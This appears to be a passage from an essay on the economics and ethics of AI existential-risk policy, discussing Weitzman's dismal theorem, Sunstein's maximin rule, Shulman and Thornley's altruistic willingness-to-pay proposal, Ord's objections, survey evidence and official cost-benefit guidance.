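Economists met a similar problem without counting future people at all. In a 2009 paper on climate change, Martin Weitzman asked how much society should give up now to guarantee one extra unit of consumption later. Let c be later consumption as a multiple of today's, and θ the curvature of utility. Leaving pure time preference aside, the answer is the expected value of c^(−θ). If y is the logarithm of c and f(y) its probability density, this is

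∫ e^(−θy) f(y) dy

As consumption falls towards zero, y goes to minus infinity and the first factor grows exponentially. If y followed a normal distribution, f(y) would shrink even faster, and the integral would be finite. But scientists have to estimate how variable the climate and the economy are from limited data. Allowing for that uncertainty gives f(y) a fat tail, which shrinks only as a power of y. The integral is then infinite, which leads to the dismal theorem's conclusion that society should give up an unlimited amount for one guaranteed unit.

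Suppose θ = 2 and there is a 1-in-100 chance that consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, a 1-in-1,000 chance that it falls to a hundredth, a 1-in-10,000 chance that it falls to a thousandth, and so on. Each deeper collapse is ten times less likely but makes an extra dollar worth 100 times more. The terms of the sum are therefore 1, 10, 100 and so on, and the total has no limit. If the list stops at a thousandth of today's consumption, a guaranteed dollar is worth about $112. Including one more collapse raises that to about $1,112.

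Weitzman made the total finite by limiting how bad things can get, with a parameter similar to the value of a statistical life (VSL). With θ = 2 and a VSL of seven times lifetime consumption, death is as bad for a person as living on an eighth of today's consumption. If consumption can't fall below that eighth, an extra dollar is never worth more than 64 times what it is worth today, and the value of the guaranteed dollar in the example falls from $112 to about $1.70. Weitzman doubted that an ordinary VSL could set the floor, because the loss at stake was civilisation. Nobody knows how to price that loss, and the total depends heavily on the price chosen.

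William Nordhaus objected that Weitzman's theorem holds only under special conditions. Besides fat tails, it requires the value of an extra dollar to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. People who risk crossing a road to save a few dollars don't behave as if that were true. If it were, any hazard with even the smallest chance of ruin, such as an asteroid strike, would also justify unlimited spending. Robert Pindyck added that once the value of an extra dollar has a limit, a thin-tailed distribution can justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one. These criticisms seem right about the infinite result, but they don't undermine Weitzman's practical point, because the worst few per cent of outcomes can still make up most of the expected loss.

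The theorem is of limited use for AI because it concerns the value of an extra dollar to desperate survivors, and extinction would leave no survivors. In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh mentions the theorem as a parallel to Jones's results but notes that those results do not rely on it.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

Caps and thresholds both rely on probabilities, which for AI are mostly guesses. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Averting Catastrophe* (2021) that regulators should usually compare expected costs and benefits, but that under deep uncertainty they can reasonably follow the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He limits this to cases where the worst outcome is catastrophic and avoiding it doesn't cost too much. He has long criticised stronger versions of the precautionary principle because precautions create their own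 risks, so a rule that forbids all serious risks can forbid every option.

That criticism matters a great deal when a government considers slowing AI down. Extinction is the worst outcome of rapid progress, but it may also be the worst outcome of a long delay, if there is an engineered pandemic that better AI could have stopped or if a less careful developer builds the dangerous system first. Maximin then ranks the two options equally. A more useful version compares the highest credible estimate of extinction risk under each option. The figures below are invented.

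| Option | Lowest credible estimate of extinction risk | Highest credible estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Continue at full speed | 1% | 20% |
| Delay for several years | 2% | 8% |

This rule favours the delay. But if one credible expert thinks a delay could raise the risk to 25%, the rule favours full speed, however many others disagree. The result depends on whom the analyst considers credible, much as the result of a threshold rule depends on how the analyst groups possibilities.

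Delay also has nearly certain costs if AI would bring large medical benefits, because people would die waiting for them. A long halt therefore probably fails Sunstein's condition about cost. Safety research, tests before release and defences against pandemics meet it much more easily. They cost little compared with the harm they might prevent, and they help whether AI advances quickly or slowly. A short pause that governments can end if it proves harmful falls in between. It gives researchers time to improve the estimates, but is worthwhile only if they use that time well and other developers pause too.

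## Should governments count future people only as far as citizens care?

A government could accept that the far future matters enormously and still hold that it has no right to spend its citizens' money on that basis. Shulman and Thornley defend a position of this kind, in which governments fund whatever passes an ordinary cost-benefit test and count later generations only through what living citizens would pay to benefit them.

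### The objection from extreme sacrifice

The argument starts from the premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. A government that based its policy on this premise would accept almost any cost for a tiny cut in risk. Under Jones's equation, for example, a government that counted 100 trillion future people would spend 84% of national income.

Shulman and Thornley write that such a government could pay researchers large salaries to leave any field that raises existential risk even slightly. It could also build colonies deep underground, where residents would live permanently cut off from everyone else and train to rebuild civilisation. To raise the money, it would tax consumption heavily and cut pensions, parks, sport and many kinds of medical care. Very strict rules on new technology would also deprive people of cures and better products.

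They call this policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that no democratic government could adopt it and keep it, because most citizens would stop supporting the government. They also see moral objections to imposing it, but they think campaigning for it would fail in any case.

Voters' refusal would not show that the premise is false. Most voters would also refuse to give half their income to people in poor countries, but that doesn't show that those people's lives are worth little. The objection is about what a government may do with taxes, so it doesn't apply to donors who spend their own money on the far future.

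### Altruistic willingness to pay

Altruistic willingness to pay is what present people would pay to benefit others, including future generations. Shulman and Thornley take the idea from the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who point out that citizens have moral commitments about nature, animals, foreigners and future generations. People are worse off when a policy violates these commitments, and Posner and Sunstein would measure that loss by what people would pay to uphold them.

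This matters most for projects that do little for the living. The main example is a refuge, a large and well-stocked shelter whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild afterwards. Suppose a refuge holds 1,000 people and has a 1% chance of being needed in the next decade. It saves ten living people in expectation, worth $100 million at $10 million a life, which would probably not cover its cost. But if it raises the chance of recovery after such a catastrophe by ten percentage points, it cuts existential risk by 0.1 percentage points. With 100 trillion future people, that is worth 100 billion lives. (These figures are invented.)

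If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for such projects, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough for extensive refuges. The $5 figure is their illustration, not a survey result.

This rule stops the far future from dominating the analysis. Raising the estimate of future people from 10^14 to 10^24 changes the budget only if it changes what citizens would pay. If each citizen would pay $5 a year out of altruism, that adds $16.5 billion over a decade, about a fortieth of the $646 billion that cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points was worth to Americans. To match that value, each citizen would have to pay nearly $200 a year.

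However, a project can pass a test based on average willingness to pay even when most citizens don't want it. If 1% of Americans would pay $500 a year and the rest nothing, the average is still $5, so a tax of $5 a year on everyone would pass. The willing 1% could instead fund the project themselves through a charity. Shulman and Thornley reply to a similar point that some people will contribute only if others do too. That is a good reason for a tax when support is broad, but a poor one when it is this narrow.

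They also ask longtermists to commit to this rule in politics, even in private and even after governments have funded everything that passes. Longtermists could still try to persuade citizens to care more about the future. Without the commitment, citizens might fear that longtermists in power would impose heavy burdens, and might shut them out of policy altogether.

### Would existential risk fall almost as much?

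Shulman and Thornley claim that their policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. First, the most promising measures, including AI safety research, already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. Second, adopting one measure often reduces the benefit of adopting another. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first probability, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other would cut it by only 0.25 more.

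A longtermist would not regard that last cut as small, since 0.25 percentage points would save 250 billion lives in expectation if there are 100 trillion to come. The example also assumes that the measures work independently, but some AI measures depend on each other. Tests that detect dangerous systems achieve little if companies ignore the results, and a regulator that can block a release is not much use without those tests. If a government judges the two separately and rejects one because its own benefits don't justify its cost, it could lose most of the benefit of both.

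The table gives a rough judgement of how some AI measures would fare. The second row uses Shulman and Thornley's cautious figure for the value of reducing the risk to Americans.

| Measure | Ordinary cost-benefit test | Strongly longtermist policy |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion of AI safety research | Probably passes | Funds it |
| A $100 billion programme that cuts the risk by 0.01 percentage points | Fails, with a benefit of $65 billion | Funds it, at about $10 per future life |
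| A refuge against pathogens designed with AI | Probably fails | Funds it |
| Safeguards against a permanent dictatorship that relies on AI | Counts only the harm to living people | Treats it as a high priority |
| A halt of 20 years in advanced AI | Fails unless the risk is high | Supports it if it lowers the risk |

If countries shared the costs, some of these measures would pass the ordinary cost-benefit test. Refuges are also a weak example for AI risk, because a system that could take over the world could probably find and break into a bunker.

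The halt is the most serious problem for the claim. Suppose that launching superintelligence today carries a 5% risk of killing everyone, and that the risk falls by a tenth each year while developers wait. In Bostrom's simplest model of waiting, living people do best with no delay, but a longtermist would wait. Waiting 20 years would cut the risk to about 0.6%, removing nearly nine-tenths of the risk that the ordinary test leaves in place.

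That gap depends on governments being able to enforce a halt and researchers using it well. It also shrinks if citizens are willing to wait for their descendants' sake. But Shulman and Thornley give no numbers for the difference between the two policies, and they label their graph of the overlap as not to scale. Their claim is plausible for research budgets, where the first billions probably do the most good, but much less plausible for decisions about how fast to develop AI.

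### Ord's objections

In an online exchange with Thornley, Toby Ord challenged Shulman and Thornley's position, denying that concern for the future must lead to extreme sacrifice. Many moral views hold that it would be especially bad to be the generation that ends humanity. Someone might see humanity as a partnership of 10,000 generations and feel bound not to end it. That gives a reason to spend more than an ordinary cost-benefit test would justify, without multiplying the benefit by trillions of future lives.

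Ord adds that people who value everyone equally, whenever they live, can still think there are limits on what a government may demand. Most people believe lives matter equally regardless of race or birthplace, but they don't conclude that a state may take everything its citizens own to help foreigners. He proposes raising world spending on existential risk at least a hundredfold, from less than 0.001% of output, and perhaps eventually to 1%. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about 0.13% of American output a year.

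Thornley answered that the charge of extreme sacrifice applies only to the best-known longtermist argument, which adds up expected future lives. He said the other arguments give governments too little guidance, because they don't show how much a billion dollars must reduce the risk to be worth spending. This is a fair criticism of the chain-of-generations idea, which supports some extra spending without setting an amount. Altruistic willingness to pay does set an amount, but only if someone can measure it.

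Ord also denies that appealing to future generations is undemocratic. He argues that voters elect representatives to act on their ideals as well as their interests, and admire leaders who see a moral problem before the public does, as some did with slavery. Thornley agrees that anyone may argue on behalf of future people, but he objects to governments spending far more than citizens would be willing to pay.

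Ord tested this with a policy that costs $10 million and saves a tenth of a life in expectation. If a life is valued at $10 million, the policy costs ten times what it is worth, yet he would not call it undemocratic. Thornley conceded the point, saying that a policy is unacceptable only if it exceeds citizens' willingness to pay both by a large factor and by a large amount of money. This concession weakens the case for a strict rule, because a government could spend a billion dollars more on refuges than its citizens would pay without being undemocratic on Thornley's definition.

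Ord's last objection was that the comparison is a straw man, because no serious longtermist wants governments to maximise total welfare and ignore what voters will accept. Thornley replied that people who know only the best-known argument might think longtermists do want that, so it is worth ruling out. He also explained that the rule determines which measures to fund and leaves advocates free to give other reasons for them. Ord then thought their views were close.

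### People who cannot vote or pay

The case against relying on citizens' generosity is that future people have no say in how generous citizens are. In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh points out that future people cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance, sue for damages or compensate anyone for protecting them, so their interests affect policy only through the values of people alive now. He calls extinction "the ultimate market failure" because most of those with a stake in preventing it are not yet born.

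If each of 100 trillion future people could send back one cent, they would contribute $1 trillion, about 600 times what Americans would pay in a year at $5 each. Because future people can't pay, altruistic willingness to pay counts what people today would give on their behalf, and people today have their own reasons to give little. By the same method, a government deciding whether to end slavery would have counted enslaved people only by what free citizens would pay to release them. That would have been a terrible mistake, however accurately the government measured the payment.

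The same objection applies to the nuclear waste that will kill a million people in 1,000 years. If Americans would pay $1 each to prevent these deaths, a government limited by their willingness to pay would spend at most $330 million, or $330 per life. Because the victims will certainly exist, the government should not limit their protection to what citizens would pay for, and voters' indifference does not excuse harming them.

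Extinction is different because it prevents people from existing. Leigh acknowledges that his argument depends on giving weight to those lives. On a person-affecting view, people who never exist lose nothing, so the market leaves nobody out. A market failure therefore cannot by itself justify counting them, because the disagreement is about whether they lose anything. When citizens disagree this deeply about a moral question, asking what they would pay is a reasonable way to set a budget.

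Leigh also gives a reason to think citizens' present answers are too low. One voter has almost no influence on a global risk, so few voters gain anything by learning about it. Politicians have little incentive to address it either, because preventing a disaster wins few votes. It would be fairer to ask people what they would pay after hearing the evidence and the arguments on both sides.

### What surveys show

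People seem to give future lives some value. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2022 survey by Caviola and colleagues in which respondents tended to judge that creating happy people is good. This suggests that many people don't hold strict person-affecting views, though it is little evidence of how much they would give up for future people.

They also cite a 2019 study by Schubert, Caviola and Faber on whether extinction is uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that nearly wipes out humanity.

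| What respondents considered | Share who judged extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| No prompt about the future | 23% |
| A prompt to consider long-term consequences | 50% |
| An instruction to suppose that future life would be much better than today | 77% |

The increase from 23% to 50% came from a prompt alone. Either many people had not thought about later generations until someone mentioned them, or they gave the answer they thought was expected. The increase to 77% is less surprising, because those respondents were judging a better future. It suggests that people care about how good the future is, as well as whether humanity survives.

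These answers don't show how much people would pay, since someone can judge extinction uniquely bad and still refuse to pay $5 a year to make it slightly less likely. If a single prompt can double the share who see extinction as uniquely bad, the results of payment surveys could also vary widely with wording. Budget officials could use payment surveys to show that citizens' concern is above zero, but should not rely on a precise figure from them.

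Shulman and Thornley hope that citizens' concern for future people will grow, and compare longtermism with environmentalism, which went from a fringe movement to a major cause in about six decades. That growth was slow compared with the pace of AI development, and campaigns can also reduce concern. Under Shulman and Thornley's rule, government spending on later generations would depend partly on which campaigns succeed.

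### Who counts in official guidance

Economists say that people have "standing" if an analysis counts their gains and losses. American agencies currently follow the 2003 version of Circular A-4, which directs them to focus on US citizens and residents and to report effects abroad separately. It also says that future citizens cannot take part in today's decisions and that society should give their interests some consideration. The 2023 revision, since revoked, was more explicit about future generations and let agencies count effects abroad in some cases, for example to encourage other countries to cooperate against a shared risk.

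The British Green Book covers effects on society in the United Kingdom. Its schedule of discount rates extends beyond 300 years, so British officials already give some weight to people not yet born.

This guidance works for people who will exist whatever the government decides, such as those who will live near a waste site. It seems to offer no method for valuing people who will exist only if a policy succeeds. An agency that added a separate term for 100 trillion possible people would therefore be doing something new.

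Altruistic willingness to pay has more support in American practice. Shulman and Thornley report that when the Justice Department analyzed rules on access to buildings, it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to help those who do. Even a few pennies from each of them would have justified the rules. The department also estimated what Americans would pay to prevent rape when it assessed a rule on prisons. In 1989 a federal court rejected a measure of environmental damage because it left out the value people place on wilderness they may never visit.

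Regulators have one good reason to be careful about counting citizens' concern for others. Someone who cares about a neighbour cares about the neighbour's taxes as well as their safety. Regulators who count only the concern for safety will approve programmes that neither person wants. The US Environmental Protection Agency has noted that this problem does not arise for future generations, who will not pay for what we do for them. That is true if the government raises the money from taxes now, but less so if it borrows.

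### Keeping far-future sums out of AI policy

Some critics would leave such calculations out of AI policy entirely. Müller and Spielkamp take this position in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy group. They agree that future people matter and that AI carries long-term risks. But they argue that if an analyst multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by a practically endless future, any violation of present people's rights looks trivial.

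The critics are right about calculations that put no limit on the far-future term. But their criticism does not apply to Shulman and Thornley's main calculation, which leaves out the far future.

Müller and Spielkamp also distrust the probabilities, because estimates of AI risk come from asking experts about something that has never happened, rather than from repeated trials, as with a coin toss. This is a strong objection to precise figures. But a government that ignores the risk is also judging that the risk is small, and it has no better data for that judgement.

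Another complaint is that longtermists favour dangers that are easy to model. Human rights violations could weaken democracy and so prevent countries from cooperating, which could leave humanity unable to deal with an existential threat. Müller and Spielkamp consider this route to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI, though they admit that the claim of bias needs more research. A longtermist could accept the point and spend more on protecting democratic institutions, which would fit MacAskill's worries about permanent dictatorship.

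They add that a focus on extinction suits AI companies because it threatens neither their business models nor their investors' returns. That may be true of research grants, but mandatory tests and delayed releases would cost companies a lot of money. They also say that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has given $336 million to AI safety research, has a powerful influence on policy. Shulman was advising the foundation when he and Thornley issued their working paper in 2024. That is a reason to check the paper's guesses about what safety spending achieves, although its proposal would restrict what longtermists ask of governments.

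The deepest disagreement is about rights. Müller and Spielkamp hold that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights, and they fault cost-benefit analysis for leaving this out. If they are correct, calculations about living people have the same problem. Respecting rights would rule out some of the sacrifices that a strongly longtermist government might impose. It could also support strict rules on AI, because a company that exposes everyone to a serious risk of death without their consent may be violating their rights, regardless of how many people would have lived later.
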